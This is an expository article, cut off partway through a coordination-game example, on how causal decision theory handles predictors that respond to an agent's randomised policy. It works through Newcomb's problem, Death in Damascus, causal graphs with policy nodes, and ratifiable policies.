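# Causal decision theory when the environment responds to the agent's policy

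## Choosing a policy when a predictor knows it

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice that ranks an agent's options by what each would bring about. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do and sets the payoffs accordingly. In the best-known puzzles, the agent simply picks an action. In others, the agent can randomise, for instance by tossing a coin, and the predictor reacts to the probabilities the agent uses. The payoff then depends on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each available action. CDT's founders wrote it mainly as a theory about actions, and how it should treat policies is less obvious.

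### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the agent's options, the possible states of the world, and a number (a utility) for how much the agent wants each outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is if the agent takes that option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities of the states have to depend on the option the agent takes, and the two main theories disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

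When evaluating an act A, evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state S by the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of S given that the agent does A. An act therefore scores well when learning that one had done it would be good news. Conditional probability does not distinguish causes from symptoms. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. EDT counts such non-causal connections between an act and the state of the world.

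CDT evaluates an act only by its causal influence. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent spreads its probability over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The expected utility of an act A is Σ P(K) U(K & A), summed over the hypotheses K. The weight P(K) is the same for every act, because the agent's acts cannot change which hypothesis is true. Brian Skyrms reached an equivalent formula by separating the factors an act may influence from those it may not. In both versions the agent holds fixed what it cannot influence, averages over its uncertainty about it, and lets only the act's effects vary.

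### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two theories disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 and restated it in a reply to readers' letters that makes up most of *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner's column in Scientific American.

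A being with an excellent record of prediction sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the second. The being has already predicted which the agent will do. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

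| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out a version with a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. If the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.75, so the expected value is $750,000. If the agent takes both, the million is there with probability 0.25, so the expected value is $251,000, including the guaranteed $1,000. Many of Gardner's readers did the same calculation for any level of accuracy and found that one-boxing is better, for someone who values each dollar equally, if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

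The argument for two-boxing compares the two options within each column of the table. Either the million is in the second box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each state, so it dominates one-boxing. The CDT calculation gives the same answer. Let m be the agent's probability that the second box is full. One-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever m is.

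An obvious objection to the dominance argument is that it treats the state of the box as independent of the choice, when the two are strongly correlated. Nozick answered with a case where such a correlation plainly should not matter. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease in the mid-thirties and also a tendency towards scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he decides to play professional baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career cannot change who his father was. He concluded that dominance reasoning fails when acts influence the states but holds when they only change our estimates of the states. He also warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one unless somebody can explain why the hard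 one is less clear. The baseball case may differ from Newcomb's problem in a way that matters, because the being in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's decision itself and the gene does not.

Two-boxers accept that most people who take one box end up rich and most who take both do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their usual reply, that the problem rewards irrationality. It also includes a concession that someone who expected to face the problem would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, because the predictor would detect it. The concession introduces a second standard, which judges a choice by whether the agent would have wanted to commit to it before the problem began, rather than by whether it is the best act now. Philosophers call this the ex ante standard, and it favors one-boxing.

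### Policies, and predictors that know them

In Nozick's version, the being leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the agent will base its choice on some random event. Later retellings often drop this clause. Without it, random choices complicate the puzzle, because one has to ask what the predictor does when an agent takes one box with probability 0.7. The answer depends on exactly what the predictor can foresee.

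The agent's policy, π, assigns probability π(a) to each action a. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1. A predictor can know π without knowing which action the agent will take. For example, the agent might be a program whose code tells it to take one box with probability 0.7, using a random number that it generates at the moment of choice. Anyone who reads the code learns the 0.7 but not the random number, which does not exist yet. If the code is too complicated to read, the predictor can run it many times and count how often it takes each action. This gives an estimate of the probabilities but does not reveal the next draw. The online post *Statistical Death in Damascus* describes a predictor that knows the distribution of a person's actions perfectly but not the decision the person will reach, because the person has access to true randomness. Predictors that also foresee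 the random number raise separate difficulties.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, built a general model of these situations in order to study how learning algorithms behave in them. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in machine learning. In a Markov decision process the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike decision process adds one argument to each rule. It consists of

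- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A;
- a transition rule T(s, a, π), which gives the probabilities of the next state;
- a reward rule R(s, a, s′, π), which gives the probabilities of the reward when the agent moves from s to s′;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Both rules must be defined even for actions that π never selects, and much of the later argument depends on this. The two examples below are "bandit" problems, which have a single state. The agent acts once and collects a reward. In any policy-dependent problem, the distribution of outcomes depends on π as well as on the action.

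The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful days would have fewer accidents, probably by enough to justify the longer journeys. If the manufacturer then made every car careful every day, other drivers would learn this and start cutting in front of them. Journeys would get even longer, and some of the safety gain would disappear. The daily experiment measures the results of careful days while other drivers react to a mixed policy, so it is a poor guide to the results of an always-careful policy. The model allows any response to the policy π, so the other drivers need not react rationally. In this respect it is broader than game theory, where the other players give their best reply.

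Some versions of Newcomb's problem do not need this machinery. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process is enough when the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. One-boxing then pays the million with a fixed probability and two-boxing pays it with a lower one, so the policy affects the expected payoff only through the actions it selects. They think their own version is more realistic for software, because a predictor may be able to inspect a program's code but not its pseudo-random choices.

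### Two values for one choice

Two quantities are needed to describe what happens in a one-shot problem of this kind. The action value q(a;π) is the expected utility of taking action a now while the environment responds to π. The ex ante value V(π) is the expected utility of having policy π, with the environment's response to π included. Since an agent with policy π takes each action a with probability π(a), the second is an average of the first:

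V(π) = Σ π(a) q(a;π), summed over the actions a.

The policy appears twice on the right-hand side. It supplies the weights, and each q depends on it because the environment has responded to it. In an ordinary one-shot problem, the policy supplies only the weights.

V(π) is an evidential quantity because it is the expected utility conditional on the agent's having policy π. Cooper and colleagues also use a conditional expectation, and they explain how a causal ex ante standard could differ. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment could affect the prediction, so CDT would favour two-boxing even when the agent was deciding whether to commit. V(π) does not depend on when or how the predictor learned the policy.

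### Newcomb's problem with a randomising agent

Bell and colleagues give the opaque box a prize of 10 and the transparent box a prize of 5. Let p be the probability with which the agent takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and its draw is independent of the agent's. One-boxing then pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its action value is 10p. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which averages to 10p + 5. Weighting the two by the policy gives

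V = p(10p) + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| p | One-boxing, q | Two-boxing, q | Ex ante value, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, which is the dominance argument again with the predictor's response in place of the sealed box. Yet V rises steadily with p and is highest at p = 1, where the agent always takes one box. Both are true because raising p also changes the predictor's response. If the agent moves a small probability δ from two-boxing to one-boxing, it takes the transparent box less often and loses 5δ. But the predictor fills the opaque box more often, and the agent gets the contents of that box whichever action it takes, so it gains 10δ, for a net gain of 5δ.

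An agent with a firm policy of one-boxing would collect the 15 in the bottom row if it took both boxes this once. No policy earns 15 on average. An agent whose policy was to take both boxes would be in the top row and collect 5.

### Death in Damascus

The second example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, one of the first full statements of CDT. They adapted an old story that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. In their wording, reproduced on the web page *Death in Damascus*, Death works from an appointment book drawn up weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies only if the book lists the city he will be in. Deciding on either city gives him reason to think that Death will be there and that he should choose the other.

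In Bell and colleagues' version survival is worth 10 and death 0. Let d be the probability with which the man stays in Damascus. Death goes to Damascus with the same probability d, again by an independent draw. Staying is then worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d, so

V = d × 10(1 − d) + (1 − d) × 10d = 20d(1 − d).

At d = 0 and d = 1 the man is certain to die and V is 0. At d = 1/2 he survives half the time and V reaches its maximum of 5. A policy of staying nine times in ten gives him 1.8. (This Death is not as dangerous as he might be: one who wanted to catch as many people as possible would always go to the likelier city, which would bring the nine-in-ten policy down to 1. Tossing a fair coin would still be the best the man could do.)

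An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the one-shot case, if the action values do not depend on π, V is a weighted average of fixed numbers and cannot exceed the largest of them, so always choosing the best action is optimal. In Death in Damascus, the action values do depend on π. Going to either city is worth 0 if the agent is certain to go there and 5 if he chooses by tossing a fair coin, and the coin toss is the only optimal policy. An optimal policy exists whenever the environment's response varies continuously with π, as it does in both examples.

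At d = 1/2, the man's best policy gives him no reason to prefer one city to the other, since both are worth 5. A CDT agent can hold a policy without wanting to depart from it if the policy gives weight only to actions with the highest causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent with the best policy always has a reason, worth 5, to depart from it. Both verdicts assume that the agent is evaluating today's action and that the predictor's response to π stays fixed. If the agent is instead evaluating π, a change in π would also change the predictor's response, at least if the predictor learns of the change, and the one-boxer would no longer have a reason to take the second box. CDT holds fixed whatever the choice does not influence, so applying it here requires first deciding whether the agent is choosing an action or a policy.

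## Intervening on the action and intervening on the policy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal graphs, a notation for cause and effect that can express exactly how choosing an action differs from choosing a policy.

### Pearl's do-operator

A causal graph consists of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, and the product of these distributions gives the probability of any full set of values:

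P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

The expression do(X = b) means intervening to set X to b. We compute the result by deleting X's own factor from the product and substituting b for X in the other factors. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it, so the intervention can affect only X and the variables downstream of it.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a small graph to separate CDT from EDT. A hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and the outcome e, and the action also influences the outcome. The two theories then compute

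- EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(s | a) P(e | s, a), summed over the states s;
- CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(s) P(e | s, a), summed over the states s.

Conditioning on an action and intervening on it differ only in the weight they give the hidden state. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. The box is full with prior probability 1/2, and the predictor errs with a small probability ε. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a full box to 1 − ε. Intervening to set either action leaves it at 1/2, so one-boxing has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

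The arrow from the hidden state to the action stands in for whatever feature of the agent the predictor detected, which has no node of its own in the graph. Read literally, the arrow would mean that the content of the box influences the choice.

The choice of graph matters because correlations alone do not determine what an intervention would do. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any action or observation. This leaves EDT's advice unchanged but makes CDT's advice match EDT's, since there is no longer a hidden state to hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

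### A graph with a policy in it

For policy-dependent problems, the natural fix is to give the agent's policy its own node. The graph then has four nodes: policy, prediction, action and payoff. An arrow runs from the policy to the action, because the agent draws its action according to the probabilities π. Another runs from the policy to the prediction, because the predictor responds to π. The action and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow connects the action and the prediction, which are linked only through the policy that influences both.

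The intervention do(a) cuts the arrow from the policy to the action and sets the action to a. The policy node still has the value π, and the predictor still responds to π, so the expected payoff is q(a;π).

An intervention on the draw cuts the same arrow, but the action now comes from another distribution π′. The predictor still responds to π, so the expected payoff is Σ π′(a) q(a;π).

An intervention on the policy sets the policy node to π′. It leaves all the arrows between the four nodes intact, so both the action and the prediction change. The expected payoff is V(π′) = Σ π′(a) q(a;π′).

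The usual notation is easy to misread. Cooper and colleagues write do(·) with a distribution inside the brackets to mean the weighted average of the do(a) values, which is an intervention on the draw. Anyone who reads do(π′) as "replace the policy by π′" will get the wrong number. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so no mixture is ever worth more under this operation than the best single action, and an agent that evaluates draws will never see a positive reason to randomize.

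The table applies the operations to an agent that always takes both boxes. As before, the prizes are 10 and 5, p is the policy's probability of one-boxing, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p.

| Operation | Chance of one-boxing this time | Policy that the predictor responds to | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | p = 0 | 5 |
| do(one-box) | 1 | p = 0 | 0 |
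| Draw the action with a fair coin | 1/2 | p = 0 | 2.5 |
| Change the policy to a fair coin | 1/2 | p = 1/2 | 7.5 |
| Change the policy to always one-boxing | 1 | p = 1 | 10 |

The agent is certain to take one box both under do(one-box) and in the bottom row, but the payoffs are 0 and 10 respectively, only because the predictions differ. In Death in Damascus, intervening on the action gives the higher payoff. A man whose policy is to stay nine times in ten earns 1.8 on average. If he flees just this once, he can expect 9, because Death will probably be in Damascus. If he changes his policy to always fleeing, he gets 0.

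*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes experiments that would measure the effect of an action and the effect of a policy. To measure the effect of an action, an experimenter finds many similar agents facing the same problem and assigns each a random action. The assignment has to come from outside the system so that the predictor cannot foresee it. To measure the effect of a policy, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of actions, and the predictor is free to respond to them. The car manufacturer's daily experiment measured the effect of an action. To measure the effect of a policy, the manufacturer would have to keep whole towns on one style long enough for other drivers to adjust.

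### What happens to V when the policy shifts

A short derivation connects the comparison of actions with the comparison of policies. Suppose the agent shifts its policy slightly towards action a. It keeps its old policy with weight 1 − ε and takes a with the remaining weight ε. Write πε for the new policy. Its ex ante value is

V(πε) = (1 − ε) Σ π(b) q(b;πε) + ε q(a;πε), summed over the actions b.

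Now subtract V(π) = Σ π(b) q(b;π), divide by ε, and let ε shrink to zero. If the action values change smoothly with the policy, the result is

rate of change of V = [q(a;π) − V(π)] + Σ π(b) × (rate of change of q(b;π)).

The bracket is the payoff from taking a now minus the agent's current average payoff, with the environment still responding to π. This is the gain an agent finds when it evaluates do(a). The sum measures the environment's response to the shift, weighted by π because the agent will almost always act as it did before and receives the changed payoffs when it does.

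In Newcomb's problem, shifting towards one-boxing by ε raises p by (1 − p)ε. The bracket is 10p − (5 + 5p), or −5(1 − p). Both action values rise by 10 for each unit of p, so the response is 10(1 − p). Dividing by 1 − p to get the change per unit of p gives

dV/dp = −5 + 10 = 5.

These are the loss on the transparent box and the gain on the opaque box described earlier. Two-boxers and one-boxers can agree on both numbers, but they disagree about whether the 10 is relevant to someone standing in front of the boxes.

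In Death in Damascus, where d is the probability that the man stays, the same calculation gives 10 − 20d per unit of d for both the bracket and the response. Both terms are positive when d is below 1/2, negative when it is above 1/2, and zero at 1/2, so comparing actions favors the same change in d as comparing policies. In Newcomb's problem, the two terms have opposite signs at every p, and the response is larger in magnitude.

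The size of the response depends on how closely the predictor tracks the agent. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability c + rp, where r measures how much the agent's policy affects that probability. With Nozick's prizes, dV/dp is −1,000 + 1,000,000r, so one-boxing is the better policy whenever r is above 0.001. A predictor that is right about a fraction x of one-boxers and the same fraction of two-boxers has r = 2x − 1, so the threshold is x = 0.5005, the 50.05% that Gardner's readers found. The bracket contributes −1,000 however accurate the predictor is, so a better record does not change a two-boxer's choice. When r is 0, there is no response and the two comparisons agree, as they do in any problem where the environment does not respond to the policy.

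### When a change of policy causes the prediction

V(π) always includes the environment's response, but an intervention on the policy includes it only if the graph has an arrow from the policy to the prediction.

Suppose programmers write a piece of software on Monday, a predictor reads the code on Tuesday, and the software acts on Wednesday. If the programmers change the code on Monday night, they change what the predictor reads, and the value of the change is V(π′). If they change it on Wednesday morning, the software acts with new probabilities, but the predictor has already responded to the old ones. Both edits rewrite the policy, but the later one has only the value of an intervention on the draw.

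With the predictor that works from DNA at birth, the genes influence both the policy and the prediction, but the policy does not influence the prediction. The causal value of a commitment therefore depends on the date from which one evaluates it. Cooper and colleagues point out that one could even evaluate it from before birth and imagine choosing the genes. V(π) equals the causal value evaluated from any time early enough for all the dependence to be causal.

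In a version of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 before choosing for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under the contract, taking the second box gains $1,000 but incurs the $2,000 fine, so even a CDT agent will take one box. A CDT agent will sign if it can do so before the prediction, because a reliable predictor will then fill the opaque box and the agent will leave with about $700,000 instead of about $1,000. If it can sign only after the prediction, the box is already full or empty, and the contract would waste $300,000. An EDT agent never buys the contract because it expects to take one box anyway.

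Timing also matters when a program plays its own copy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose somebody can rewrite one program after the copying but before the game. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that it should be rewritten to defect, which changes only that program's policy and gains 1 whatever the other program does. Somebody writing the original program, knowing that it will play its own copy, sets both programs' policies and does better by making it cooperate.

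Some philosophers consider it a defect in CDT that its advice at the time of action can differ from what the agent would earlier have bound itself to do. In 1989, David Gauthier examined choices in problems similar to Newcomb's from this earlier standpoint. According to Barnett's Oxford master's thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Christopher Meacham argued in 2010 that the mismatch is regrettable in any decision theory that has it. Meacham was responding to Frank Arntzenius and colleagues, who held that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He proposed that agents choose the policy that looks best by their initial credences, the ones they would have with no evidence. Barnett takes from Preston Greene the objection that one-boxers reason from an earlier time,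 which is not the same as reasoning without evidence.

### A proof that the two evaluations coincide

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a causal agent, intervening on a policy and intervening on an action give the same result. This is consistent with the table above, where one gives 10 and the other 0, because they define a policy intervention differently.

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is an observation with a utility attached. A policy is a rule that picks one definite action for every possible history. The hidden state s influences the actions and percepts throughout, and every action or percept can influence later ones. Intervening on the policy means setting the present action and every later action in the agent's life to the one the policy picks for the history at that point.

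The proof asks how probable the next percept is under this long string of interventions.

1. The do-operator deletes all the action factors. For each hidden state, what remains is its probability given the past, multiplied by the probabilities of the next percept and of every later one.
2. The later percepts are not of interest, so one sums over them. The probabilities of the final percept add up to 1 whatever the history before it, so its factor drops out. The same is then true of the one before it, and so on back to the percept after next.
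3. The remaining sum is Σ P(s | past) P(next percept | s, past, present action), which is exactly the formula for intervening on the present action alone.

Later actions influence only what comes after them, and no action influences the hidden state. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is part of the hidden state, so setting the agent's present and future actions, however many there are, doesn't change the prediction. "Policy" in this model means a list of actions, and the model has no separate policy node that influences the prediction. The agent can influence a prediction only by an action it takes beforehand, such as signing the contract.

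EDT does split into two versions in the same model. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and later it may meet a kitten. An evidential agent that conditions on its whole policy notices that it would refuse to pet the kitten, takes this as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor. One that conditions only on its next action has no such evidence yet and goes to the doctor. Future actions can be evidence about the hidden state without influencing it, and a causal agent ignores such evidence, so CDT has only one version here. (It goes to the doctor and pets the kitten.)

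The theorem is therefore correct for its model, but it does not show that intervening on the policy instead of the action makes no difference in Newcomb's problem. That depends on whether the model should include a separate node for the policy.

### Decision rules as nodes

MacDermott and colleagues give every variable a second node, called its mechanism, whose value sets the variable's probabilities given its other parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy when the agent decides only once. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, and another runs from that mechanism to the prediction. Setting the decision cuts its link with the decision rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas setting the decision rule changes the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

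They mostly use deterministic rules and represent randomising as observing a random source before acting. The four-node graph above instead puts the probabilities in the policy node, which is more convenient when a predictor responds directly to those probabilities.

In these graphs, decision theories differ in which node the agent evaluates, whether it conditions or intervenes, and which links count as causes. The table gives four of the six combinations that MacDermott and colleagues consider.

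| Theory | How the agent evaluates its options | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the action | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the action | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Policy-based CDT | Intervenes on the policy, counting physical causes only | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | Intervenes on the policy, counting logical consequences too | One box | One box | Cooperate |

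In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the million is there, and the predictor puts it there if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. Choosing a policy helps here only if the agent ignores what it has seen when comparing policies. If it takes the full box as given, it cannot gain anything through the prediction by changing its policy. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents that always take both boxes collect $11,000 on average. Agents that take one box when the million is there, and both when it is not, collect $990,010 on average.

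The last column shows that choosing a policy is not always enough. Two programs with the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma. The code is a common cause of both policies, so changing one program's policy after the code has produced it does not change the other's, and an agent that considers only physical causes will defect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory treats the agent as choosing its decision procedure's output everywhere the procedure runs, so the other program's policy changes too. MacDermott and colleagues consider it a serious gap that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of such a logical intervention by observation or experiment.

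Barnett defends policy-based CDT, which considers only physical causes and so needs a physical object for the policy node. It uses the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For software, this is the original source code, even if it is only pseudocode on a napkin. Suppose a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node and is causally upstream of both agents, so each should cooperate with the other. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm, each agent's policy begins with its own student's design. Changing that design would not change the other agent.

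Policy-based CDT can give different recommendations depending on where in time the policy node is placed. In a case due to Soares and Fallenstein, which Barnett discusses, a researcher has obtained an agent's source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100. The researcher will release it only after becoming confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. Soares and Fallenstein thought that policy-based CDT would recommend against rewriting, because the researcher works from the original code and the agent would lose $150 instead of $100 if the virus came anyway. Barnett replies that the original code is the policy node and influences the researcher, so the theory recommends rewriting. They disagree because Soares and Fallenstein place the node after the researcher gets the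 code, while Barnett places it before.

Barnett's rule also leaves unclear which underlying causes of an action count as part of the policy. Suppose a brain lesion inclines some people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. The lesion must not count as part of the policy, or the theory will treat smokers as choosing whether to have the lesion. Barnett thinks the lesion is intuitively separate from the policy, but concedes that the general line between the two looks worryingly arbitrary.

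### Whether agents choose acts or policies

Barnett bases the argument for choosing policies on what a principled choice involves. People who take one box do so for reasons, and those reasons apply to every problem of the same kind. Barnett defines a policy as a list that pairs decision problems with acts, so an agent that is free to choose its act in each problem is also free to choose the corresponding entry in the list. Deciding to take one box is then also deciding to be, and to have been, the kind of agent that takes one box, which is what the predictor responded to.

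Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar conclusion in 2012. As Barnett describes his account, the full graph of Newcomb's problem contains a node for the agent's decision, which causes both the act and the prediction. To work out what to do, the agent uses a reduced graph that omits the decision node and adds an arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn uses this arrow to show that the act and the prediction have a common cause, which he thinks the agent controls, not that the act influences the past.

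Defenders of standard CDT dispute that the agent controls its policy. According to Barnett, James Joyce holds that a CDT agent facing the boxes may wish it had the options of a one-boxing agent, but it does not have them. The predictor has already read the agent's program, and nothing the agent does now can change what that program was. If the agent's deliberation is simply that program running, its decision reveals what the program was without causing it, and CDT considers only what a decision causes. A defender of CDT can even grant that agents choose their policies and still deny that the effects of having had a different policy are relevant to the choice.

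Barnett's argument also works less well for agents that randomise. It treats the policy as determining the act, so that an act identifies a policy. But if an agent randomises, taking one box once is compatible with every probability p of one-boxing above 0. The agent has to choose p, perhaps by setting the bias of a coin, and it also makes that choice at a particular time. If it sets the bias after the predictor has read its program, a causal evaluation treats the new bias as an intervention on the draw.

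Evaluating policies has its own problem when the agent's past actions may not fit the best policy. In an example that Barnett developed with help from Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, with a $100 discount if the agent registered last year. The agent cannot remember whether it registered and assigns probability p to having done so. The best overall plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. Joining now has an expected value of 100p − 50 dollars, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least 1/2. Under a theory that required agents to do their part in the best plan, the agent should join whatever the value of p. Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ on the present act. Policy-based CDT then gives the same answer as CDT here, and the two differ only when something in the environment responds to the policy.

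This repair does not help with a case that Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. A psychologist tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks the agent for $5, and on heads he pays $1,000,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should keep the $5, since the million can no longer be won. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett's theory does not condition on observations made after the policy was in place, so under it the agent should pay. Barnett accepts this result but admits having no compelling argument for it in this case. Barnett instead defends the theory with the case of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he can tell that she will pay once she is home, and she will pay if she ignores the fact that she is already home.

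An agent that sides with Joyce and evaluates only its act still has to consider its policy, because q(a;π) is undefined until π is specified. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's opinion about π doesn't affect which act it should choose, since two-boxing is better by 5 at every p. In Damascus it does, because the man should flee if he thinks he is more likely to stay, and stay if he thinks he is more likely to flee.

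## Policies that causal decision theory can endorse

Suppose the man in Damascus assigns probability 9/10 to staying. Staying is then worth 1 and fleeing is worth 9, so CDT recommends fleeing. But a man who always follows this recommendation will flee, so his belief was wrong. If he corrects it, he expects Death in Aleppo, staying is worth 10, and he should stay. If he then corrects his belief again, he expects Death in Damascus and should flee.

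A CDT agent with a belief about its own policy takes an action that maximises q(a; believed policy), and its choice may make that belief false. The man escapes the cycle only if he believes that he will stay with probability 1/2. Both cities are then worth 5, so CDT permits any choice, including tossing a fair coin, which would make his belief true.

### Compatible policies

Cooper and colleagues call a policy compatible with CDT, or ratifiable, if an agent that believes it has the policy finds no better action than the ones the policy might select. In symbols, π is compatible if

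q(a;π) = max q(b;π) for every action a with π(a) > 0,

where the maximum runs over all actions b. (Their full definition also covers agents that are unsure which of several decision points they are at.) Since V(π) is the average of the action values, weighted by π, the condition amounts to V(π) = max q(b;π). An average equals the maximum only when every number with positive weight does.

Causal decision theory permits a compatible policy but doesn't necessarily favor it over the alternatives. A man who believes that d is 1/2 has no causal reason to toss a coin rather than stay, but his belief remains true only if he tosses the coin.

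Bell and colleagues call this condition strong ratifiability and also define a weaker one, weak ratifiability. A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same value, even if some action it never takes would be better. Every deterministic policy meets this condition because it takes only one action. Always taking one box is therefore weakly ratifiable, although taking both would yield 5 more. The weak condition matters mainly for learning agents, which may stop trying an action and never learn its value.

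### Compatible policies in five problems

With two actions, one can find all the compatible policies by checking the two deterministic policies and looking for any mixtures at which both actions are equally good.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by 5 at every p, so the only compatible policy is always to take both boxes. This earns 5, while the best policy earns 10. In Death in Damascus, the only compatible policy is to choose by flipping a fair coin, which is also optimal.

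An asymmetric version of Death in Damascus gives the man an even chance of escaping if he meets Death in Aleppo. Meeting Death is then worth 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus, and avoiding him is worth 10 in either city. Let f be the probability that the man flees to Aleppo. As before, Death goes there with the same probability, by an independent draw. Fleeing is worth 5f + 10(1 − f) = 10 − 5f and staying is worth 10f. The two are equal at f = 2/3, which gives the only compatible policy. The ex ante value is

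V = f(10 − 5f) + (1 − f)10f = 20f − 15f²,

which is also highest at f = 2/3, where it is about 6.67. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, discusses a problem with the same structure, called the Mean Demon. A correct prediction costs the agent 50 if it chose one act and 100 if it chose the other, and a wrong prediction costs nothing. Dividing those payoffs by ten and adding 10 gives the ones used here.

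Whether the two standards agree depends on which payoff is asymmetric. Suppose that Death always kills the man when they meet, but surviving in Damascus is worth only 5 because his business is in Aleppo. Fleeing is now worth 10(1 − f) and staying 5f. These are again equal at f = 2/3, so the compatible policy is unchanged. But V is now 15f(1 − f), which is 3.33 at f = 2/3 and reaches its maximum of 3.75 at f = 1/2. The man is indifferent between the cities at the compatible policy, yet he would do better with a policy of staying more often. That policy would draw Death to Damascus more often, while the man would still usually be in Aleppo, where his survival is worth more.

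Some problems have several compatible policies. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The agent's opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy. If p is the probability of a, then a is worth 2p, b is worth 1 − p, and

V = 2p² + (1 − p)².

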